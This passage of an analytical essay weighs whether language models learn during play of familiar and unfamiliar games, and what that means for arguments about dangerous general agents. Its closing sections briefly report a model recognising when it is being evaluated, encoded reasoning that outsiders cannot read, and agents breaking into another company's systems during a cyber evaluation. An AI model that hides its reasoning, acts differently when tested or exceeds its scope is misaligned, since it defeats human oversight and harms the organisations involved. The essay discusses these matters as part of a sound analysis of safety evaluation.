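Opus 5.5 was about 6 points ahead of Opus 5 early on and 8 points ahead at the end, so most of its advantage was there from the first few playthroughs. Astra's lead over Sol in OpenCode grew from 10 points to 20, which looks like better learning. But Sol in Codex was almost level with Astra in OpenCode, so part of that growth may come from Astra handling an unfamiliar harness better. Gemini's Flash line got worse on both counts, so release dates alone don't predict learning.

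In both benchmarks, the strongest models of autumn 2026 improve with practice, and a higher starting level accounts for a good deal of the progress between generations. The results for older models differ. GPT-5 Mini, the weakest model in Learn2Play Bench, improved by 9 points, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not improve over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. The most likely reason is that the games require different kinds of learning. A player who discovers in Learn2Play Bench that hard work doesn't earn promotions can use that fact at once and soon see the result, because the games are short. In Earthborne Rangers, the model has the rules from the start and has to improve its judgement over hours of play, with several compactions between a decision and its consequences.

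In Earthborne Rangers, a better first playthrough mostly reflects better planning and reading. In Learn2Play Bench, the rules are missing and differ from what a model would expect, so it has to discover some of them to do well in its first few playthroughs. Part of Opus 5.5's early lead there is therefore probably faster learning, but comparing early with late scores counts it as a higher starting level.

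## Are newer models improving as fast as on Pokémon?

On Pokémon, models went from getting lost to finishing the game in little more than a year. In early 2025, a Claude model playing Pokémon Red on a public livestream got stuck less than halfway through. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that a newer one had finished FireRed, a remake of the same game, from screenshots alone. Progress on less familiar games is harder to compare with this because each test has its own scale and starting date. As far as the results can be compared, ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen at least as fast as Pokémon results, and NetHack scores have risen much more slowly. That order doesn't match how well the training data covers each game.

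### The Pokémon record

In the main Pokémon games, the player crosses towns, forests and caves, wins eight badges from gym leaders, then beats the Elite Four (four strong trainers in a row) and a champion. Most of the figures come from people who run or watch livestreams of models playing. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* gives step counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives them for o3 and GPT-5. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) covers the later Claude models. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gemini runs, which Joel Zhang set up.

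| When | Model | Game | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Game state as text, route finder, critic model | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Map of explored areas, helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, critic model | Finished in 106,505 steps (813 hours) |
| 2025 | o3 | Red | not given | Finished in 18,184 steps |
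| 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | not given | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| August 2025 | Gemini | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | Means to write its own tools and helpers | Finished after more than 160,000 turns |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Map of explored areas, route finder | Finished in 9,454 steps (108 hours) |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Means to write its own tools and helpers | Finished in 17 days |
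| November 2025 to February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Labelled screenshots, notes | Stuck in the last cave after about 200,000 steps |
| From February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Labelled screenshots, notes | Last cave after 30,000 steps, then stuck |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | The same, plus zoom and saved screenshots | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished, steps not given |

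A step is one reply from the model, and a reply can press one button or a dozen, so GPT-5's 6,470 steps against Gemini's 106,505 don't mean that GPT-5 played 16 times better. Hours include the model's thinking time, so they depend on how fast the provider's service runs. GPT-5.1's 108 hours on Crystal were about three times what a person needs.

### Better models or better harnesses?

Zhang kept changing the Gemini harness during the first run. Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the stream's information page, describes a second copy of the model that reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. Its suggestions came from its training data, not from a guide, and were often wrong. After Zhang's adjustments, the same model finished Blue in about half the time, according to GamesRadar+'s *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was*. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby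 and colleagues, 2026) gives that time as 406 hours. Since the model was the same, the speedup came from the harness and luck.

David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who runs the Claude stream, gave his model fewer aids but also changed them. He removed a critic model and some hints about the graphics, then added the zoom and screenshot tools before Opus 4.7 played. Opus 4.7 could also press more buttons per step. One viewer guessed that it would look slower than Opus 4.6 if measured in button presses instead of steps.

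Still, Opus 4.7 finished the game and its predecessors didn't. The obstacle was Victory Road, the last cave, where the player pushes boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 rarely recognised the switches, while Opus 4.7 saw them without the zoom tool. Another viewer remembers that Opus 4.6 did notice the odd tile but usually took it for an item or decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles. By this account, Opus 4.6 learned to identify switches during the run but lost that knowledge when it deleted the note while tidying its files.

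A few comparisons use the same harness for each model. *Orak* (2025), which tests language models on a range of video games, scored models on Pokémon Red out of 100. GPT-4o got 38.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9, DeepSeek-R1 75.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.3, while eight smaller models got zero. In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and used 60% fewer tokens.

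The gap between the two Gemini models grew later in the game. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished the game using 1.88 billion tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges and was on course to need more than 15 billion. Much of the difference came from one lighthouse, where the player has to drop through a hole in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro tried this after it ran out of safer ideas, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the badge. The total for a whole game therefore depends heavily on how a model behaves when it gets stuck, and one obstacle can account for most of that total.

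#### A harness that the model improves itself

In a 2025 competition run by Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, no leading model got far in Pokémon Emerald without an elaborate harness. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was reaching 98% of the 31 milestones up to the game's third gym with only screenshots, buttons and a text map of the tiles around the player. The text map helps, but it contains no route or list of objectives.

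In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues then let the model improve its own harness during play. At regular intervals, a second copy of the model reads the recent moves, looks for failures such as walking in loops, and edits the player's instructions, helper agents, code and notes without restarting the game. With these edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all 31 milestones at a median cost of $130, compared with $215 without them. The smaller Gemini Flash barely benefited, and the smallest model, Flash-Lite, got worse.

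This is within-run learning on a familiar game. The top tenth of the route-finding programs that the model wrote at first found paths nearly 50% worse than the ideal, but soon came within 10% of it. The average program did worse. The model had to be good enough to diagnose its own mistakes, which matches the results on the unfamiliar games, where the weakest models gained least from memory.

### What training supplies, and what it doesn't

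The Pokémon guides in the training data list the order of the towns, which types of attack beat which, where to find each item, and which creatures individual trainers use. In 2025, Gemini got further than an early Claude partly because it had learned in training that the player has to cut down a tree to leave one city.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page*, a blogger called qingze shows how much a model can already know before a run. Anthropic had published no code, step count or cost for its FireRed run, so qingze built a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, qingze gave Fable 5 one screenshot and the model's own notes, and told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. The model won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40.

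Its reasoning, however, was full of remembered facts. On turn 78 it wrote that the rival was about to choose Charmander and start a fight, before either had happened. It also described an errand, including which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect, 141 turns before the game mentioned it. The instruction to ignore its memory evidently didn't work, so evaluators who want to exclude prior knowledge will have to change the game instead of the prompt.

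The same run contains a small case of learning. Near the start, the model bumped into a ledge, searched along it for a gap, and noted that ledges can be crossed only downwards. The note survived dozens of compactions, and ledges never held the model up again. Any guide would have included this rule, but the model seems to have used it only after seeing it hold in the game.

Training doesn't teach a model where it is standing or what the coloured squares in front of it are. Opus 4.5 knew that it had to cut a tree to enter the fourth gym, yet spent about 8,000 steps walking round the building and trying to cut through its roof. It then needed more than 50,000 steps in an office tower because it mistook the key it was looking for, which lay on the floor, for an irrelevant character. Harness builders have mostly worked around such problems. Of nine open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined,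 only one gave the model only screenshots, and several read the player's exact position from the game's memory.

The models had read Pokémon walkthroughs from the start, and viewers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew the plot as well as its successors did. The progress since then must therefore come mainly from getting better at seeing the screen, keeping useful notes and noticing when a plan isn't working. Qingze cites an Anthropic comparison in which, after 14,000 steps, an older Claude Sonnet model had 31 disorganised note files and was stuck in the second town, whereas Opus 4.6 had ten files in folders, a list of lessons from its own failures, and three badges. Those abilities would help in an unfamiliar game too.

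### Changing the familiarity and keeping the model

The best test of familiarity would give the same model a game it knows and an altered version of that game. Some of the Pokémon runs happen to come close to this. Gemini needed more than 160,000 turns to finish Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, compared with 106,505 steps for Blue. It fought each member of the Elite Four between 18 and 20 times. But Gemini played Yellow Legacy on hard mode and with a different harness, so the extra turns are weak evidence about familiarity.

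The streams also use versions of Red and Blue to which fans have added colour. Every model has at first mistaken the Pokémon Centre in Cerulean City, where creatures recover, for a shop, because the building has a blue roof. In the later official games, shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centres have red ones. The models applied that knowledge to this game and took a while to rely on what the screen showed instead. Fable 5 also recognised the story in Qingze's copy of FireRed, a Chinese fan translation that changed all the on-screen text but not the map or the plot.

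Another approach is to add knowledge instead of removing it. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a benchmark of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a company that dominated the genre in the 1980s. The games can take people 30 hours or more. Each model plays every game twice, once with the official hints and once without, for at most 500 steps each time, so only the help differs between the two runs. The harness keeps the complete history in the context.

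These games, like Pokémon, have had published solutions for decades, and they don't require vision. But the models of August 2025 treated objects as picked up when they weren't, and most failed to climb back down a cliff in *Wishbringer*, though they only had to reverse the directions that had taken them up. All of them struggled in the maze in *Zork I*, perhaps the most thoroughly mapped maze in any game. So tracking position is a separate difficulty that neither better vision nor familiarity with the game removes.

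Epoch AI's runs with a strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers offer a similar comparison. None of these tests fully isolates the effect of familiarity. A better test would shuffle Pokémon's type table, rename its creatures and rearrange its towns, then run the same model on both versions in the same harness. A large drop in performance would show that the model had relied heavily on what it remembered, and its later play on the altered version would show whether it could recover.

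### Comparing the rates

| Game | Early result | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, many aids | Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets stuck, from February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro finishes Blue, May 2025 | 3 months |
| Pokémon, few aids | Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets stuck, from February 2025 | Opus 4.7 finishes Red, May 2026 | 15 months |
| NetHack | 1.57% on average, late 2024 | 20.61% in the best leaderboard playthrough, September 2026 or later | About 2 years |
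| BALROG, all six games | 32.6%, late 2024 | At most 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, released November 2025 | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Earthborne Rangers | Flat and evidently below 10 of 21 objectives, July 2026 | Above the median recruit on average, by October 2026 | About 3 months |

(The 67% is a ceiling worked out from Gemini 3 Pro's results in Crafter, MiniHack and NetHack, on the assumption that it played the other three games perfectly. Its true average was probably lower.)

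The percentages measure different things. Pokémon results mostly show whether the model finished. BALROG's NetHack figure is a person's chance of winning from the point the model reached, and ARC-AGI-3 squares a ratio of move counts. A model can also finish a game while playing very slowly. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) has models race through video games. In Pokémon Blue, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge, while Kimi K3 never got past the opening errand. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames of game time, Sol 283,474 and Grok 477,140, compared with a human record of about 40,435.

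#### Distance from human play

Models' Pokémon results look less impressive on a scale like ARC-AGI-3's, which squares the ratio of human to model moves. In Karten, Grigsby and colleagues' tests, average players reached Emerald's first gym badge in 82 minutes, while Gemini 3 Flash, the fastest of five models in the same harness, took about 144. Squaring that ratio gives a score of 32%. GPT-5.1, which took three times as long as a person on Crystal, would score 11%. Opus 5's 160,021 frames would score 6%, but that compares it with a record holder, a much harder standard than ARC Prize's median player. These are ratios of time, not moves, and the Emerald and Crystal times include the model's thinking, so they understate how directly the models played. Still, they show that a model can beat Pokémon and be far less efficient than a human.

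Conversely, counting only finished games would have made progress on ARC-AGI-3 look slower at first, because models had finished only one of the 25 public games before Opus 5.

The top score in NetHack requires winning, which takes dedicated players years, while many children reach the ending that earns the top score in Pokémon. Someone who played NetHack for one afternoon would probably score a few per cent, as the models do, so the models may be close to a typical beginner even though they are very far from 100%. For Earthborne Rangers, the scores of Epoch AI's recruits provide a better human baseline.

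#### Time to the ceiling

Progress can be compared in months even when games score in different units. Astra came within 0.1 points of the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after launch, with memory features but no advice about the games. Gemini took three months to finish a Pokémon game with extensive aids, and Claude took 15 months with few aids. Astra reached perfect scores on Earthborne Rangers within two months of the first report, using the card that Epoch AI later banned.

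This measure favours the newer tests. Models were already much stronger when ARC-AGI-3 appeared than when the first Pokémon stream began, so progress on it is timed from a more advanced starting point. ARC Prize could also have set the test's difficulty so that current models failed only narrowly, in which case a small improvement in the models would produce a large jump in scores.

#### Scores against general capability

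Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one measure of a model's overall strength. Comparing how models of similar strength do in each game corrects for the different starting dates.

| Model | Index | Pokémon | NetHack, average | ARC-AGI-3, Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129.3 | 38.9 of 100 in Orak | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | Red, stuck in the last cave | 2.0% | – |
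| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | Crystal, finished | 6.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | Emerald, 98% of milestones to the third gym | 2.6% | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | Red, stuck in the last cave | – | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | Red, finished | – | 0.18% |

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red the same spring it scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. From GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, models gained about 24 points on Epoch AI's index and went from the early part of one Pokémon game to the end of another, but their NetHack scores rose by only six points. Small differences on the index mean little, since Epoch AI's interval for Opus 4.7 runs from 153.5 to 163.9.

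On ARC-AGI-3, general capability predicted scores poorly. GPT-5.5 has a general capability index of 158.6, three points above Opus 4.6, yet it scored slightly lower. Opus 4.8, at 158.3, scored 1.5%, and within two months Opus 5 reached 30%. A steady rise in general ability would hardly produce such a jump unless the games require several skills at once. Alternatively, developers may have improved something specific, possibly through notation that persists from turn to turn or practice on similar puzzles.

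### Why NetHack lags

In spring 2026, models that could finish Pokémon scored below 1% on games they had never seen, which fitted the claim that models lag on unfamiliar games. By September the claim no longer fitted, because scores had risen fastest on the games with hidden rules and had risen little on NetHack, whose rules are public. Novelty may have delayed progress on ARC-AGI-3, but something else must explain the slow progress on NetHack.

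Length of play can't be the whole answer, because a NetHack game takes 10,000 to 100,000 moves and Gemini's first Pokémon run took over 100,000 steps and ended in victory. Pokémon is also more forgiving. A player who loses a battle returns to the last Pokémon Centre with all their creatures, so Gemini could fight the Elite Four many times in one playthrough. In NetHack, a single mistake can end the game. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports a success in another forgiving game. Portal is a 3D puzzle game in which a player who dies restarts from a recent point, and Astra finished it in 3,336 tool calls.

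When death is permanent, a small chance of a fatal error on every move makes long games much harder to survive than short ones. With one fatal error per 1,000 moves on average, a player survives a 300-move game about 74% of the time and a 10,000-move game about once in 22,000 attempts. In Pokémon, the same error rate would only slow the player down. The combination of game length and permanent death fits the results better than any single factor, and it explains why five lives in the same dungeon raised NetHack scores.

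Randomness matters too, because remembered routes are useless in a new dungeon, while Pokémon's towns and ARC-AGI-3's levels stay the same. But it isn't decisive, since the card game Slay the Spire also changes its map and cards with every playthrough, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often as Opus 4.8. The company also found that persistent notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Anthropic was advertising its own model, and the page with these results gives neither the number of games nor the underlying scores.

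Models have trouble reading the map and controlling the character in both Pokémon and NetHack, but harness builders have put far more effort into Pokémon. Gemini had a text map and specialised helpers in 2025, whereas BALROG's standard agent has no tools. Average NetHack progression stayed below 2% even when programs handled single moves, so better aids of this kind would probably close only a small part of the gap. A searchable log helped more than those programs did.

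How much developers trained for each game is the hardest factor to judge. After Opus 4.7's win, a reader asked whether Anthropic had trained it on Pokémon. Another replied that the company would have done so earlier, and that the improvement looked incremental. Anthropic advertises its FireRed result and OpenAI advertises ARC-AGI-3, so both companies at least have a reason to care about those games. ARC-AGI-3's puzzles are also short and automatically scored, which makes it easy to produce many similar ones for training.

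Training also raises scores on NetHack. The small Qwen model that Cupiał and colleagues trained on the game scored more than twice the average of the 14 models that used the same movement programs without such training. It beat most of the leading commercial models, although it is far weaker than they are overall. This suggests that the leading models had little specific training on NetHack, and that part of the slow rise in NetHack scores reflects developers' priorities rather than a limit on what frozen models can do.

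## What a gap between familiar and unfamiliar games would show

Any player does better at a game they already know, so a gap between familiar and unfamiliar games doesn't by itself show that a player can't learn. A chess master will start badly at an unknown board game. To tell whether a player can learn, we need to see whether the gap narrows with experience. Suppose two systems both score 80 on a familiar game and 20 on their first attempt at a new one. If one has reached 70 on the new game after ten playthroughs and the other 25, only the first has learned much, although both started with the same gap.

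In spring 2026 the starting gap was very large. Opus 4.7 could finish Pokémon Red but scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Such results support an argument about how dangerous AI systems can become.

### The sceptical argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A dangerous general agent, meaning a system that could do serious harm in many fields without people preparing it for each one, must master situations that its training did not cover.
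2. Frozen models don't master such situations during a run.
3. Newer models built in the same way don't do so either.
4. Therefore, current methods won't produce dangerous general agents.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. Patel comes close to the first premise when he doubts that AI will greatly change the world without learning on the job. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues state the second. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as writing that if a language model plays a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure". They add that even small changes to a game's design can defeat a system that plays the original better than any person. Their conclusion is about human-level intelligence, not danger.

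*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for good reasoning, plenty of knowledge and exact checks on answers, and these are a reason to expect the second and third premises to hold. The paper concludes that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", whereas people can reason in fields they know little about. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet said in March 2026 that either general intelligence is possible and will eventually solve these games unaided, as ordinary people do, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task.

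The best support for the third premise came from Epoch AI's July report on Earthborne Rangers, which found no sign that models' ability to learn during a run had improved over the previous year.

#### How the premises hold up

The first premise is nearly true by definition if "general" means able to handle anything, but it is weaker if "general" only means very broad. Companies now put billions of dollars' worth of data into training, and Epoch AI notes that this has made it harder to say where the limits of that training lie. A company could train a system on law, accounting, logistics and persuasion one after another, and the result might operate in most organisations without having to learn much during a run. *ARC-AGI-3* itself predicts that automation will spread like this, starting wherever the necessary data exists and the investment pays off. Such a system would still fail in some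 very strange situations, but it could do a lot of harm in familiar ones.

The second premise is false as a general statement. The models that Li and colleagues tested improved with practice when they kept their memory and stayed level or got worse when they lost it, and Astra solved most of ARC-AGI-3's hidden-rule games without any advice on how to play them. A narrower version is true: frozen models learn well when feedback is quick and clear, but much less well when a decision's consequences appear hours later, as in Earthborne Rangers and much of NetHack.

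The third premise was reasonable in July but has little support now. A sceptic also has to infer that later models won't improve at this because newer ones haven't. The evidence for that step was one year of results on one obscure game, with only a few runs per model, and the pattern changed within three months. Models have improved quickly at other games too. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely win the card game a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest. These wins don't show how much of the better play comes from learning during the game, but they make it harder to argue that progress stops outside a few favoured tests.

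Even if the second and third premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to a frozen model within a single run. Developers also now retrain models on tasks the models failed, and give them files that remain available after a run ends.

### The optimistic argument

The opposite argument uses the same games:

1. A player can't win a game with hidden rules without finding out the rules while playing.
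2. Scores on such games went from below 1% to most of the available points in less than six months, and the models' weights were still frozen during play.
3. Therefore, the ability to learn from context grows as models get stronger.
4. Therefore, the remaining limits are temporary.

Amodei's view that broad training plus learning from context may be enough is close to this. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, supports the middle of the argument in a statement printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, where he describes a step change in how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went much further while presenting the product at its launch. Live Science reports that he said people might one day look back and decide that general intelligence was created at about this time. ARC Prize doesn't make that claim.

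The first premise mostly holds for ARC-AGI-3's private games, although training on similar puzzles could reduce how much a model has to find out.

The step to the third premise is less secure. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. If learning simply grew with a model's overall strength, that jump should have come with large jumps elsewhere, but Astra gained little or nothing on other indexes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on its broad index at Astra's launch, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored only two points above Sol on the company's coding index, though it used a third as many tokens. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index put Astra at 166 and Sol at 162.

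General indexes may give little weight to learning during a task, so a model could get much better at it without scoring much higher on them. Alternatively, OpenAI may have made a narrow improvement, such as better note-keeping or giving the model practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic's Opus 5 had already reached 30% in July, so at least two companies would have had to make such narrow improvements at about the same time, which is quite possible because both could aim at the same public test. Astra's results on Learn2Play Bench count somewhat against the narrow explanation, since those are text games that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3's grids.

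#### From small games to large ones

The optimistic argument ends with a forecast that the games support only weakly. ARC Prize's games are deterministic, so a tile that opens a door once will always open it, and one test is enough to learn the rule. Outside such games, the same action often has different results. Suppose a good strategy succeeds 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. A player would need about 65 trials to tell with 95% confidence which one it was using. A model that learns a rule from one observation has not shown that it can learn from 65 noisy ones, which also requires keeping a fair record of the failures.

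ARC-AGI-3's games also have a definite end, and the player can see when a level is complete. Progress is harder to judge in a more open-ended game. Vals AI, a company that tests models, let Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the model got further than any AI system had in that test. Then an exploding monster destroyed the chest holding its most valuable items and the bed that marked its restarting point. Astra spent the next several hours doing almost nothing except growing potatoes. It still recorded small facts about the game, including a note that a tall green thing ahead had been sugarcane and not one of the monsters, but it didn't produce a new plan. This was one playthrough of a heavily documented game, and plenty of people would also lose interest after such a loss. Still, ARC-AGI-3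 would rarely reveal this kind of failure, because its games are short and a player can restart a level.

Models in these tests also can't carry what they learn from one game to the next. Astra played 55 semi-private games and began each one with empty notes. A person who played all 55 would probably get better at such games. The evaluators impose this limit, though, and a company using a model could let it keep its notes.

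### How ARC Prize and Epoch AI read their own results

ARC Prize said that Astra "clears this bar", meaning that the model can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach goals in it without specific instructions. It saw the result as progress towards generalization, but not as general intelligence. It explained that the test is tightly bounded and that its closed-ended games don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

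ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The low scores in March could therefore rule out general intelligence, since a system that fails at even one thing most people can do doesn't meet this definition. The high scores in September can't confirm it, because they show success at only one kind of task. A critic could suspect that ARC Prize changed its standard after models improved, since its launch paper had cited their weakness in new domains as a key argument that they fall short of general intelligence. But ARC Prize also said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

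The September result undermines part of the launch paper's argument. If models still depended on task-specific training in the strong sense, Astra's 62.7% in a harness without any strategy would be hard to explain, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games. Chollet's second option, in which AI always needs human help with each new task, also looks wrong for tasks of this size. But this doesn't establish his first option. He argued that a general intelligence would solve ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't imply that any system that solves it is a general intelligence.

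Epoch AI's July report concluded that, for now, AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It judged that repeated play helped very little in a game that training hadn't covered, and that using more computing power while a model was in use couldn't fix every weakness. It acknowledged that the models might do better with a different harness.

The October gains of two to five objectives from practice weaken the claim about repeated play. Epoch AI now says that models have modestly improved at learning through notes, and that intelligent enough models can show this even in a harness that may still hold them back. Practice seems to stop helping early on, but Epoch AI had probably dropped its longer runs before it could try them with Opus 5.5, which gained the most.

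It is hard to say whether the broader claim about training still holds. Scores on this one game would rise if models had become better at learning in general, but also if companies had started to train on long card and board games, which Epoch AI thought would help. In the second case, models would still be limited by their training, but the training would cover more games. Testing the same models on a second obscure game of similar length, one that no company has a reason to train for, could show which happened.

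### Do game scores predict unfamiliar work?

Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers as a stand-in for learning a job or reaching a new scientific understanding, because it thinks figuring something out from scratch is similar in each case. That is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce. Epoch AI's chart of Earthborne Rangers scores against its general index shows which models play better than their overall strength implies, but neither the scores nor the index measures performance at work.

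The most encouraging precedent is ARC Prize's first set of grid puzzles, which ordinary language models did poorly on for years before OpenAI's first reasoning models did well on them in late 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this result signalled the abilities that later made coding agents useful. That is ARC Prize's retrospective account of its own test, and it rests on one case. Programming is also the field that best fits the paper's two conditions, since code is plentiful and a computer can check whether it runs. The case is therefore little evidence about fields where examples are scarce or results are hard to check automatically.

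Other results count against a close link. In the software engineering part of Epoch AI's index, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, although Astra leads the index as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that the institute sets for its employees. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3. Excellent play is evidently not enough to meet that standard, though it could still predict which model comes closest.

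Some anecdotes suggest the opposite. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model worked out how the lights, knob and joystick worked by studying the two programs that run the device, then produced six playable games on its first try. ARC-AGI-3 also requires a player to discover what the controls do, but by pressing buttons rather than reading how the device works. Mollick also asked the model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Whether anyone will pay for the newsletter is unknown. Mollick chose the tasks himself and enjoys such demonstrations,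 so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

A proper study would use the same harness to measure each model's learning gain on unfamiliar games and its improvement over repeated attempts at unfamiliar work. It would then check whether the models that gain most on one also gain most on the other. With eleven models, as in the main comparison by Li and colleagues, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. The study would also have to control for general strength. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so results on games and work could rise together for reasons unrelated to learning.

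### Learning after the safety tests

AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to help decide which safeguards to apply. Epoch AI points out that these tests would be less informative for a system that can learn on the job, because it could gain such abilities after release.

Let S(n) be how well a system performs a dangerous task after n attempts. If evaluators allow n attempts and later users allow a larger number N, the tests miss

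S(N) − S(n)

If a system doesn't learn, its score doesn't change with more playthroughs, and the test result remains valid. In Earthborne Rangers, Opus 5.5 scored five objectives higher after ten playthroughs than after two. If the game stood in for a dangerous skill and a company had set its limit at 15 objectives, a model that scored 12 after two playthroughs would look safe, but with the same gain it would score 17 after ten. Only the gain of five is real in this example. The July result was therefore somewhat reassuring about safety, though disappointing as a measure of progress, and the October result removes part of that reassurance.

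Evaluators can reduce the problem by letting a model practise until its scores level off and then testing it. But the level it reaches depends on the harness, and somebody may build a better one after release. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that never reads its full history. It builds each prompt from five stores, two of which hold summaries of earlier games and rules for recurring situations. Without the optional stores it won three games out of ten on the easiest setting, and with the rules it won six. With so few games, two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The researchers also wrote some of the rules by hand or generated them from templates, so the extra wins don't show that the agent taught itself. In a more relevant comparison, agents that kept updating their memory between games reached difficulty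 levels 6 to 8, while agents that didn't reached levels 2 to 4. A frozen model can therefore probably keep improving for as long as someone preserves its files.

An operator can copy the files containing one agent's notes and programs to any number of other agents, whereas a person can't pass on a skill so quickly or widely. Overseers can also read these files, which gives them a chance to notice what an agent has learned. Outsiders don't have that chance with encoded reasoning, which Astra needed for its best scores.

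The game results contain no example of a model acquiring a dangerous ability through practice. Skills like hacking or laboratory work may also need feedback that is harder to get than a game score. Pre-release tests have other weaknesses unrelated to learning. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

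### Danger without learning

The sceptical argument is about general agents. But a system could also do serious harm with skills it already had when its developer froze its weights, so a poor result on an unfamiliar game would be weak evidence that it is safe.

Software security is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July reported that models showed little sign of learning from experience in Earthborne Rangers, but it also reported signs that AI was finding software vulnerabilities at scale. The programmer Simon Willison compares models on several security tests, including ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra later scored 100%. Both models scored lower on ExploitGym, Sol at 30.3% and Astra at 42.4%. On ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard, Sol scored only 7.8%. Willison found Astra's strength in security unsurprising after the Hugging Face incident, in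 which OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems during a cyber evaluation.

*ARC-AGI-3*'s two conditions would lead one to expect this. Code and descriptions of old vulnerabilities are plentiful, and an attack either works or fails, so developers can train for it with exact feedback. Attacking a new system also involves instance novelty more than rule novelty, because the program is new but programming languages and common mistakes are well known. NetHack is similar in that respect, and models still play it badly, but that doesn't imply they hack badly. The difference may be that an attacker can often fail without consequence and try again, whereas a mistake in NetHack can end the game.

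A human operator can also supply the adaptation that a model lacks. If a defence behaves unexpectedly, the operator can look at it, decide what to try and give the model a more familiar task. The first premise of the sceptical argument then fails for the model and operator together, because the operator deals with whatever the training didn't cover.

Failure on unfamiliar games still gives some reassurance, because it suggests that a system working alone will cope badly when events depart from its training and is unlikely to get much more capable through practice after release. That matters for whether an agent could carry out a long operation against people trying to stop it, but has little bearing on how well the agent performs a single step it has trained for. OpenAI's safety thresholds apply to particular fields. According to thezvi, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity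 and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach High for AI self-improvement.
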